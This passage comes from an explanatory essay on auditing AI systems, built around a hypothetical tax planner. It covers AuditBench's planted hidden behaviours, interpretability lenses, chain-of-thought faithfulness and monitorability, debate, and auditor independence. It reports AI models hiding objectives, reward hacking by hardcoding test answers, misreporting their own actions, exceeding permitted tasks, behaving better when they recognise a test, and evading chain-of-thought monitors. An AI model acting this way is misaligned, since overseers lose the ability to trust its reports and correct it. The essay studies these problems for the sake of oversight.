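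Access to internals makes it much easier to search for bad behaviour. Auditors who can only send queries have to guess which cases might make the planner favour the official figure and try them one by one. With the internals, they can calculate how each small change to a case would affect the decision, and keep changing the case in the most promising direction. They can also retrain a copy of the system to find out whether it still has harmful abilities that its developer tried to remove. In some language models, retraining on a small number of examples brought such abilities back.

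Examining a model's internals can also provide evidence that a problem is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might pander to its users' politics. Auditors who can only query the chatbot can only collect conversations in which it doesn't pander. If auditors could look inside the model and show that nothing there distinguishes conservative users from liberal ones, they would have a stronger reason to believe that it never will.

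Training records would probably be the quickest way to find out that the planner might be aiming at the official figure, but they would not be enough to prove it. The CoinRun agent's records would show that it was rewarded only for coins, yet it learned to head for the end of the level.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any audit needs, at minimum, to query the system. Queries are easy to repeat and work regardless of what is inside the system. Their results also reflect how the system would behave in practice, unless it behaves differently when it recognises a test. Even then, queries are necessary, because auditors who only read documents might never see the system make a decision.

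Developers worry that giving auditors deeper access to their models will lead to leaks. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could run their analyses through the developer's servers without being able to copy the model, or work at the developer's offices, much as international inspectors visit nuclear sites.

### An audit step by step

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained language models to have hidden behaviours and then had an AI investigator look for them. One model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. The investigator did not know this. A successful audit went like this:

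1. The investigator used a tool that made the model write the user's side of conversations. The model invented users who said they were from Anthropic, which was a clue to what its training data contained.
2. From this, the investigator formed the hypothesis that the model treated people from Anthropic differently.
3. To probe this, it tested how the model responded to users from different AI companies.
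4. The responses confirmed the favouritism.

With this tool, the investigator identified the behaviour in 14 of 16 attempts. Without it, the investigator rarely did.

Auditors might start with a hypothesis suggested by the training records, that the planner aims to raise the official consumption figure. To test it, they could write 200 pairs of cases in which a measure would raise consumption by the same amount, with the two cases in each pair differing only in whether tills record the purchases. Suppose the planner approves the measure in 180 of the cases with recorded purchases and 60 of the cases without. This result fits the hypothesis, but it also fits a planner that aims to raise real consumption and doubts any figure that till records don't confirm.

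The auditors could separate these explanations by adding a reliable independent survey of the unrecorded purchases to every case. If approvals rise to about 180, doubt probably caused the difference. If they stay near 60, the auditors have good evidence that the objective is wrong. They could confirm this by predicting the planner's decisions on new cases, such as the seed tax, before running them.

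### How often audits succeed

AuditBench consists of 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's interests. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour by training a model either on conversations that displayed it or on documents that described it. They also used two methods to train the models not to confess, so there are four versions for each behaviour.

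The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It made 16 attempts on every model with each of 13 sets of tools. It ended each attempt with ten guesses, and the attempt succeeded if another language model judged any of them right.

| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation only | 35.5% |
| Also having the model continue many pieces of plain text | 58.0% |
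| Also having the model write the user's side of many conversations | 53.2% |
| Also writing the start of many of the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Also reading reports from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Also altering the model's internals to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools used a helper model to generate many varied prompts. Without the helper, the same techniques did no better than ordinary conversation, partly because the investigator often didn't use them. For example, it never tried the simple version of text continuation in two thirds of the attempts where that tool was available.

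Some tools found useful evidence but did not improve the audit as a whole, a problem Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. In one case, a model cheated on programming tasks by writing the expected test answers into its code. A tool that reads the model's internals found patterns related to the format of programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding. Altering models to be more honest made the audits worse, because the models often admitted to faults they did not have and the investigator followed these false leads.

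Tools that read or alter a model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on some of the easier models, but lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points on models with the stronger training against confession. Across all tools, the investigator succeeded 51.3 percent of the time on the easiest type of model and 22.2 percent on the hardest.

An audit of the planner might succeed more or less often than these rates suggest. A more capable investigator might do better, and in an earlier exercise three of four human teams found a hidden objective. But this investigator had ten guesses, a generous number, and knew there was something to find. Deliberately planted behaviours may also leave clearer traces than an objective that emerges gradually in training. Many planted behaviours, such as flattery, appear in ordinary conversation, whereas the planner's objective might appear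 only in rare cases like the seed tax.

An audit that finds nothing would therefore be weak evidence that the planner has no hidden objective. Suppose auditors initially think there is a 20 percent chance that it has one. If their audit would detect a hidden objective 22 percent of the time, finding nothing lowers that chance only to about 16 percent. If it would detect one 58 percent of the time, the chance falls to about 10 percent. In theory, a builder can also hide a behaviour behind a secret trigger so well that no feasible test will find it.

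### Reading a model's internals

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by Anthropic in July 2026, introduces the Jacobian lens, a way to read some of what a language model represents but does not write. Each layer of a language model turns the text into long lists of numbers. The lens calculates, for every word or part of a word in the model's vocabulary, how much a pattern in these numbers raises the chance that the model will write it now or later, averaged over a thousand texts. Researchers can then list the words the model is most ready to write, even if it never writes them.

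The researchers tried the lens on a model that another team had trained to exploit biases in the system that scored its answers, and to hide this aim. "Reward" and "bias" were among the lens's top 25 words at the start of the model's answers, even on unrelated questions such as what 17 times 23 is. Neither word appeared when they used the lens on a similar model without the hidden aim. An older method, the logit lens, found neither word in the model with the hidden aim.

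Researchers can also change a model's internals to test what causes a behaviour. In a staged scenario that gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a chance to blackmail someone, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", and the model attempted no blackmail in 180 runs. After the researchers removed the patterns for such words, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. Recognising the test therefore explains some of its good behaviour but not all, since it still did not attempt blackmail in most runs.

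The lens has serious limits as a way to identify an objective. It lists words without showing how they relate. If "consumption", "statistics" and "raise" appeared while the planner evaluated the seed tax, auditors could not tell whether it was pursuing the official figure or had detected that the figure was misleading. The lens can also miss ideas that have no single-word name, and researchers cannot make sense of some of its lists. Well-practised behaviour may bypass the patterns the lens reads, so a planner that had favoured the official figure for years might continue to do so without the lens showing it. The researchers do not claim that the lens alone is enough to monitor a model.

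The researchers also knew which words to look for in the test on the hidden aim. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the internals of language models, has replicated some of the findings on an openly available model. For now, the lens is probably best used to find clues that auditors can follow up with probes.

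### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

A developer can act on a failed test without knowing the objective behind the behaviour. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in some internal tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without checking first. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that it did worse than the previous model on two safety evaluations, and describes the decision as a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds.

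The model had also become less likely to stop before finishing a task, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to make a model push through obstacles and still stay within its permitted scope. OpenAI has not yet identified the cause, but one possible explanation is goal misgeneralisation. A model rewarded for finishing tasks may learn to treat a missing permission as one more obstacle.

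OpenAI could stop the release without knowing the cause, because a few clear cases of a model exceeding its permission show that it can. But this decision depended on OpenAI's willingness to act on its own tests. Outsiders do not know which two evaluations the model did worse on, so they cannot judge how bad the results were or whether earlier models should have failed too.

OpenAI will keep the same underlying model for future versions, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. It plans to look for the root cause of the deception and train the model further by rewarding correct behaviour. As with the CoinRun agent, rewarding the right behaviour may not produce the right goal. The next version could learn to ask permission only in situations that resemble its training, so OpenAI will need to test it in situations unlike its training.

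## Checking the system's reasoning

Auditors who are unsure of the planner's objective can still ask why it made a particular decision. Suppose it raises the tax on diesel from €0.57 to €0.65 a litre, and the owner of a haulage firm wants to know why. People use the word "explanation" for three different answers to her question.

### Why the tax on diesel went up

One answer is the full computation that produced the figure, but nobody can read it. It starts from hospital records, sensor readings and fuel sales, and runs through millions of multiplications inside a neural network.

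Another is a simplified account that a person or a second program writes afterwards, such as "the tax rose mainly because hospitals near main roads admitted more children with asthma". The haulier can understand this, but it may not accurately describe how the system computed the tax.

She might also get a justification, which gives reasons to accept the tax regardless of how the planner arrived at it. For example, the justification might be that the best studies put the harm from the last litre sold at €0.65, and that the legislature has decided fuel taxes should equal that harm. She can check both claims without knowing anything about the planner.

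A planner can give a good justification for a decision even when the computation behind it was bad. Suppose the planner aims to raise the official consumption figure, and expects more expensive diesel to make people buy bus tickets, which tills record, instead of getting lifts from neighbours, which they don't. If the studies are sound, €0.65 is still the right tax, and the justification is enough for anyone who only wants to know whether to accept it. But the justification would not help auditors predict the planner's next decision, which might be to tax bicycles for the same reason. They would need evidence about the computation to do that.

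### Explanations made afterwards

A program can produce a simplified account of a decision by rerunning it with small changes to the inputs. If the tax falls by five cents when asthma admissions are 10 percent lower, but by only one cent when sales are 10 percent lower, the program reports that admissions mattered more. This is useful evidence about what the decision responds to, at least for small changes.

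Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, objected to relying on such accounts in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). She argued that a simplified account can't match the original model everywhere, because if it did, people could use the account instead of the model. If the two agree on 90 percent of decisions, the account is wrong about one decision in ten, and a person affected by a decision does not know whether the account is wrong about theirs. Rudin also showed heat maps that mark which parts of a photograph influenced an image classifier. For a photograph of a husky, the map of the evidence for "husky" looked much like the map for "flute".

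She proposed making important decisions with models simple enough to read. She argued that these are usually no less accurate than complex models when the data consist of meaningful facts such as age or income. Her main example was COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict reoffending from more than 130 factors. A few rules about age, sex and past offences did about as well. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid reported a similar result in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018). A formula using only age and the number of previous convictions was right about 67 percent of the time, compared with about 65 percent for COMPAS. Neither figure is high, and keeping COMPAS secret evidently did not make it more accurate.

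Choosing a simpler model has sometimes meant giving up a lot of accuracy. In the 1990s, American researchers trained models to rank pneumonia patients by their risk of dying. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1, a neural network scored 0.86 and a simple statistical formula 0.77. The researchers still recommended the formula, because a readable model trained on the same data had rated patients with asthma as low-risk. These patients had died less often, but only because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to send home could have killed some of them. The neural network had probably learned the same pattern, but nobody could have found it by reading the network.

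In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues built a readable model for this problem that was about as accurate as the best alternatives they tried. The asthma pattern was a single term that doctors could remove. So simple models had seemed less accurate partly because researchers had not worked hard enough on them. Rudin's argument is weaker for photographs, speech and free text, where the raw data have no meaningful columns and simple models usually do much worse.

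The planner would need both kinds of data. Its builders could require a readable last step that multiplies the amount of each pollutant in diesel exhaust by its harm per gram and adds the results to get the tax. The haulier could then see that soot accounts for, say, 41 cents of a 65-cent tax. If a neural network estimated the harm per gram from satellite images and hospital notes, people still couldn't see how it reached that number, but everyone would know where the number entered the calculation.

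### Reading the chain of thought

A planner built on a language model would also write a chain of thought, the intermediate text that comes before its answer. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, argue that people have an unusual chance to catch misbehaviour by reading this text.

Their argument starts from how transformers work. As a transformer produces each word, information passes upwards through its layers and can't return to the lower ones. The model can put an intermediate result through the lower layers again only by writing it down and reading it back. It therefore has to write during any sufficiently long reasoning, much as a person needs paper for a long multiplication. Models also tend to think out loud when they don't have to, and some have written "Let's hack" before exploiting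 a flaw in a task.

None of this guarantees that the text is complete. Researchers test its faithfulness, meaning whether it reports what actually influenced the answer, by planting hints:

1. They ask the model a multiple-choice question and note its answer, say C.
2. They ask again, adding a hint such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B".
3. If the model switches to B, they conclude that the hint influenced it.
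4. They check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used six kinds of hint to test whether a model's reasoning mentions what changed its answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hints that had changed its answer 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39 percent of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so length is not a sign of honesty. When training rewarded models for exploiting hints, their reasoning mentioned doing so less than 2 percent of the time.

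*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 open-weight models. The rates ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 percent and depended more on how developers had trained a model than on its size. These figures are approximate, because classifying the same responses in different ways changed the overall rate by up to 12.9 percentage points. A keyword search found an acknowledgement in about 87.5 percent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 percent of the final answers, so auditors who saw only the planner's published reasons would miss most such acknowledgements.

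*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. This is fair, because a summary can be accurate about what it includes and still leave something out. But that doesn't help an auditor much. If the planner's reasoning about diesel described the asthma data correctly but omitted a minister's request for more revenue, the auditor would miss the information they most needed.

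Monitorability, or whether someone reading the text could catch misbehaviour, is the more practical property for safety. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) measures two aspects of it, legibility (whether a reader can follow the text) and coverage (whether the text contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer). Korbak and colleagues note that hint tests mostly use simple questions, which a model can often answer without writing anything. The 25 percent rate may therefore be too pessimistic for long plans. But a decision that takes an official a week might be simple enough for the planner to make without writing out its reasoning.

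### Keeping the text readable

Korbak and colleagues call this chance to monitor models fragile. Developers now train models heavily on whether the final answer is right, which doesn't specifically reward them for reasoning in clear English. New designs may also let models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Developers can also make the written reasoning less reliable as evidence by trying to improve it. If engineers reward the planner for reasoning that looks public-spirited, it will produce such reasoning regardless of what it is actually doing.

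Korbak and colleagues recommend that developers measure how well a model's reasoning can be monitored, publish the results and consider them when deciding whether to train or release the model. They make no recommendation on whether to show the reasoning to users, because publication would press developers to make it look respectable. This is awkward for a democracy, because a law requiring the planner to publish its chain of thought might make that text worthless as evidence. It may be better to let auditors read it in confidence. Korbak and colleagues also accept that some direct training of the reasoning might improve safety enough to justify losing some visibility.

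In September 2026, a leading model proved harder to monitor than its predecessor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, and that it sometimes avoided detection when tests instructed it to. The Stack, a technology news site, quotes the company's model card as describing a "substantial decrease" in monitorability. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking text, and concluded that developers need ways to audit a model beyond reading its reasoning.

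OpenAI also considers Astra better behaved. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But a model that misbehaves less can still have more undetected misbehaviour if monitors catch a smaller share of it. For example, monitors that catch 90 percent of 1,000 cases miss 100, while monitors that catch 70 percent of 500 cases miss 150. Fewer flags are also weaker evidence of good behaviour if the flags depend on text that has become less revealing.

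According to Fortune (2026), Astra uses looped transformers, a design that passes information through the same layers repeatedly and so allows more reasoning between written words. Several safety experts told the magazine they worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the design so far that nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and now runs a forecasting organisation, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard.

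### Why checking can be easier than finding

An honest chain of thought can still be too long or too hard for anyone to follow. People may be able to check the conclusion anyway, because checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. It takes some time to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,633, but anyone can confirm in a minute that 89 × 97 works.

Many claims have no such quick check. If the planner claims that diesel does €48 million of harm a month across a million streets, an official can't add up the harm herself. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a way to settle such claims. Two AIs take turns making short statements for and against an answer, a person decides which one gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards the winner. The proposal depends on the paper's central claim that "it is harder to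 lie than to refute a lie".

A debate between two AIs can help a judge check a claim that is too large to verify directly. Suppose one AI, Alice, says there are 170 primes below 1,000, when there are 168. The judge can't count them all, so Alice has to split her total, and she says there are 95 below 500 and 75 above. If a total is wrong, at least one of its parts must be wrong too. Her opponent, Bob, knows that the upper half contains only 73 and challenges that figure. Alice has to split it again, and after about ten splits they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to check whether that number is prime. For a billion numbers, about 30 splits would be enough.

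The same method would narrow the argument about diesel from a million streets to one in about 20 splits. The judge could then send someone to read the sensor there. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves a more general result. In theory, if a debate can decide a question at all, the number of points the judge needs to examine grows only with the logarithm of the question's size.

Irving and colleagues also describe the advantage of debate using complexity theory. A judge who checks answers directly can handle the class of problems called NP, whose solutions can be checked quickly. If both sides of a debate play perfectly, the same judge can handle PSPACE, which covers everything a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. They present this as an analogy, since real AIs don't play perfectly and real judges make mistakes.

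### Arguments too tangled to refute

Perfect play assumes that debaters have unlimited computing power. In the example of the primes, Bob had to know how many there were in each half. Without unlimited computing power, as Beth Barnes described in 2020, a dishonest debater can break a claim into smaller claims that neither side can settle. The planner might justify its diesel tax with 5,000 statements about engine chemistry and traffic. Its opponent may know that the argument as a whole is wrong but be unable to say which statement is false, so it can't show the judge a specific flaw. Barnes found such obfuscated arguments in actual debates between people.

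*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules to deal with this. Alice still breaks the claim down, but Bob now only has to estimate how likely each part is to be true. To win, Alice has to pick a part and show that his estimate is too high or too low. If she has hidden the error so well that she can't find it either, she can't show that Bob's low estimates are unreasonable, and she loses.

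Some correct arguments also lose under this method. Suppose a conclusion needs 20 independent statements to be true. If each is 99 percent likely, the conclusion is about 82 percent likely. If Bob puts each at 95 percent, the conclusion falls to about 36 percent. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee a win for an honest Alice only if she can find an argument that small changes in the estimates don't overturn. An honest Bob can beat a false argument on average even without this condition, so when the method errs, it tends to reject a correct argument rather than accept a false one. An earlier version of their paper had an error in its main theorem, which three of the researchers found and corrected.

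### What happens when people judge debates

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on questions about science fiction stories. Two AI models that could read the story argued for different answers, while the judge could see only the question, the two answers and the debate. The debaters had three rounds of up to 150 words each. They could quote from the story, and a program marked which quotations were genuine. For comparison, other judges questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for the wrong answer half of the time.

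| Help for the judge | Human judges | AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| One adviser | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

More persuasive debaters made the AI judges more accurate, while more persuasive advisers made them less accurate. The debate result is good evidence for the central claim in this setting, because it means extra skill helped the honest side more. When human judges got a debate wrong, it was usually because the AI defending the right answer had argued badly.

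Much of the debates' success probably came from the verified quotations. Khan and colleagues warn that without them, a debater could invent a different story. Their debaters' only advantage over the judges was having read the text, whereas the planner would also be better at reasoning.

Later experiments without a hidden text have had more modest results. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people chose between two statements about little-known scientific and technological developments. About half of them started with a mistaken belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised their accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, while hearing one adviser made no significant difference. When groups decided by weighted vote, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. Guessing would score 50 percent, however, and a judge who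 is right 58 percent of the time is too unreliable a basis for approving a tax. Results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, a drop that may be due to chance.

Style can also sway a judge. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, gave 369 people debates about detective stories whose culprits the researchers knew. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical device such as needless jargon or extra length. This moved verdicts towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points, whether or not that side was right. The researchers had kept only debates in which the device also swayed at least one AI judge, so a typical device may have a smaller effect. An AI trained to win debates would have a reason to look for the devices that work best.

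### When a weaker AI is the judge

People can't judge millions of tax decisions a day, so most of the judges would have to be AIs. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tests AI judges on programming and logic problems. A stronger model proposed a solution, a copy of it acted as critic, and a weaker model decided whether the solution was right. The critic helped in three of five pairings. In those, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic had no clear advantage, and the judge mostly summarised the criticism. Further rounds of argument brought no measurable improvement, so one independent criticism may work nearly as well as a full debate and use much less computation.

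Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the two conditions are easy to test before anyone relies on a critic. The planner's auditors could give the critic and the judge 1,000 past tax decisions with known errors and count how many errors each finds alone. If the critic finds no more than the judge, it's probably not worth having.

Debate may be more useful during training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google model on mathematics problems, using a weaker model as the judge of whether each answer deserved a reward. Without a critic, the model learned to convince the judge of wrong answers, so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer. The best accuracy was 74.7 percent with a critic and 72.6 percent without one, compared with 77.3 percent when the researchers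 rewarded the model for matching the known answers.

The critic needed a 150-word limit because without one it won almost every debate by writing more, even against correct solutions. Such a limit may stop a critic from properly explaining a subtle error.

### Who checks the checker?

If only an AI can follow the planner's reasoning, people have to trust that AI, and any AI that checks it would need checking too. Gumbau Mezquita argues this formally. He says that any supervisor able to audit a general AI must itself be a general AI, so each new supervisor raises the same problem as the last, and adding more supervisors never produces an unconditional certificate.

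The argument fails where a checker can be much simpler than the system it checks, as with the workshop's shadow prices and the proofs about the xv6 kernel. People can examine a small checker once and then use it on the work of any AI, so the regress ends with the checker.

Gumbau Mezquita's argument has more force against a checker that learns from examples. *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) studies such checkers, which read a chain of thought and decide whether each step follows from the ones before. Suppose the engineers know that one of a million possible rules correctly separates good steps from bad. The number of examples they need to train a checker that is usually right grows with a measure of the rules' variety, and for a million rules that measure can't exceed 20. If the checker must never accept a bad step, the number of examples may instead grow with the number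 of rules.

Engineers would therefore usually have to tolerate some errors. Balcan and colleagues argue that accepting a bad step is often worse than rejecting a good one, because the system goes on to build on the bad step. But they also show that, for some sets of rules, accepting one more bad step prevents arbitrarily many wrong rejections.

Debate avoids the regress by having two equally capable AIs check each other and a person decide a small question at the end. It doesn't produce a certificate, and it fails if the AIs share a blind spot, as the students' missile programs did, or if both gain from the same wrong answer.

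### Which decisions come with certificates

Whether the planner needs a clever checker depends on which part of a decision people doubt. For the diesel tax, the possibilities are roughly these:

| Question | What a simple checker can establish |
|---|---|
| Does €0.65 follow from the published figures and formula? | Yes or no, by repeating the calculation |
| Can the program ever exceed the legal maximum? | That it can't, if the builders supply a proof |
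| Do refineries make the best use of their crude oil? | That they do, if the score and limits are weighted sums and the planner supplies shadow prices |
| Would another tax do better? | That one would, according to the model, if somebody finds it, but usually not that none would |
| How many drivers will buy smuggled fuel? | Nothing beforehand, though people can later compare the forecast with what happened |
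| How much should a child's asthma count? | Nothing, because this is for the legislature to decide |

The planner's builders can extend certificates to more of its reasoning by requiring it to submit every tax with its inputs, formula and full calculation, and by rejecting any tax that a simple program can't reproduce. The neural networks would still supply some of the inputs, and checking those would require debates, human experts or later measurements. The haulier could check the arithmetic on a laptop, but if she thinks the planner has attributed asthma to diesel when wood stoves caused it, somebody would have to go back to the hospital records and air samples.

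## Who audits the system, and who pays

The haulier can't do that herself. Hospital records are confidential, and even if she had them, she would need training in epidemiology to separate the effects of diesel from those of wood smoke. Nearly everyone living under the planner would be in her position on nearly every question. They would have to rely on someone else to check, as they already do with bridges and banks.

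Suppose an institute examines the records and reports that diesel causes most of the asthma near main roads. The haulier can't repeat the work, but she can ask about the institute:

- Would it lose money by reporting something else?
- Did it take its own air samples, or rely on a summary from the ministry that runs the planner?
- Can its staff tell diesel soot from wood smoke?
- Could the ministry have stopped it from publishing?
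- If it had blamed wood stoves, would anyone have had to change the tax?

These questions concern the auditor's independence, access, competence and freedom to publish, and what happens after a bad result. A bad answer to just one of them can make a report nearly worthless, even if everything in it is true. If twenty institutes examine the planner and the ministry blocks the three reports that found serious faults, the public reads seventeen honest, favourable reports and gets a false impression of the planner.

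### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from factories in India. Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required plants that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year to take readings. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate. Even so, plants and auditors said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200, which was less than the cost of taking the readings, so some auditors were evidently not taking them.

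Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. They took all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to file this kind of audit. Half of the plants in each region, chosen at random, came under new rules for two years, while the rest kept the old system. The new rules were:

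- The plant had to use an auditor whom the researchers assigned at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- Each reading had a 20 percent chance that an independent agency would return unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, and repeat it.
- In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how well their readings matched the repeated ones.

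Under the old system, 29 percent of audits reported a reading within the legal limit when the repeat measurement was above it. Many of these false readings were just under the limit. The new rules cut such false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement came from the rules rather than better auditors.

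The plants' average pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, including closure, for plants far above the limit. If the regulator had ignored reports of high pollution, more honest auditing might not have made the air cleaner.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the rules as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each rule contributed, though they found some evidence that paying for accuracy helped by itself. They also warn that the results may not apply to other industries. But the repeat visits show how a few checks can deter cheating across many reports. If an auditor invents ten readings, and each has a 20 percent chance of a repeat visit, the chance that none is checked is 0.8^10, or about 11 percent.

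This would work well for the parts of the planner's audit that a second team can repeat exactly, such as recomputing the tax on 10,000 sales. It would work less well for checking the planner's objective, because a second team could miss a hidden objective as easily as the first.

### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Gujarat's auditors were competing for cheap work, but a large firm with a reputation to protect can fail too. Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms in the world, approved the accounts of the American energy company Enron while Enron was hiding its debts. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. According to *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025), Andersen ignored signs of fraud because it did not want to upset a valuable client. Enron went bankrupt in December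 2001, and thousands of people lost their jobs and pensions. Andersen's staff had shredded Enron documents, and a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the firm had collapsed.

Fees from Enron were less than 1 percent of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the firm had much more to lose from a scandal than from losing the client. But the Houston partners who handled the account depended on Enron for a large part of their business. The people who do an audit, and not only their firm, therefore need to be able to report an unfavourable result without risking much of their own business.

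Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created a body to license, investigate and fine the auditors of public companies. The act also restricted what else auditors could sell to the companies they audit. Companies still choose and pay their auditors. Three former heads of the stock market regulator asked Congress to make companies change auditors regularly, but it did not. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues wrote that they knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed the incentives of outside auditors.

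### New York's audits of hiring software

New York City was one of the first places to require audits of automated decisions. Under Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, employers that use software to screen applicants or candidates for promotion must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that the software is being used.

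The auditor compares how often the software selects people from different groups. If it selects 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the women's "impact ratio" is 30/40, or 0.75. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of discrimination, but this law sets no minimum ratio. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the software without breaking this law, though it might break others. The employer picks and pays the auditor. The auditor must have had no part in building or using the software and must have no financial interest in the employer or the vendor. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones.

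Lucas Wright and colleagues measured compliance in *Null Compliance* (2024). Student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, which covers only software that replaces human judgement or largely decides the outcome, and each employer decides whether its own software does. Someone who finds no report can't tell whether the employer ignored the law, judged itself exempt or uses no such software.

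The city was not detecting non-compliance either. New York State's comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible department had received only two complaints in two years, and three quarters of the comptroller's test calls to the city's helpline never reached the department. The department had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

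Complaints are a poor way to enforce such a law, because applicants may never learn that a program rejected them. The planner's customers would see the tax on their phones, but they would be no more able than those applicants to tell whether anyone had audited the planner.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

Developers of the most advanced AI models have mostly given outsiders only brief access, on the developers' terms. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models know about dangerous biology, agreed on five business days to examine OpenAI's Astra before its release but got four, NPR reports. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work. According to a voluntary standard for evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Daniel Kokotajlo told NPR that evaluators accept developers' terms because the companies "have all the bargaining power".

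This began to change after July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research examine internal records of the attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to having outside evaluators work inside it for longer periods. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same and said the evaluators would have "employee-like access".

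Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had started work. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms differ considerably, as two of the arrangements show:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
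| Information | About what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Code, data, training results and unfinished models that bear on agreed questions |
| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages employees to share information as they would with a colleague | Only employees OpenAI has approved, though Apollo can suggest others |
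| Publication | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public | Apollo can publish its own conclusions, but OpenAI can limit the evidence that goes with them |

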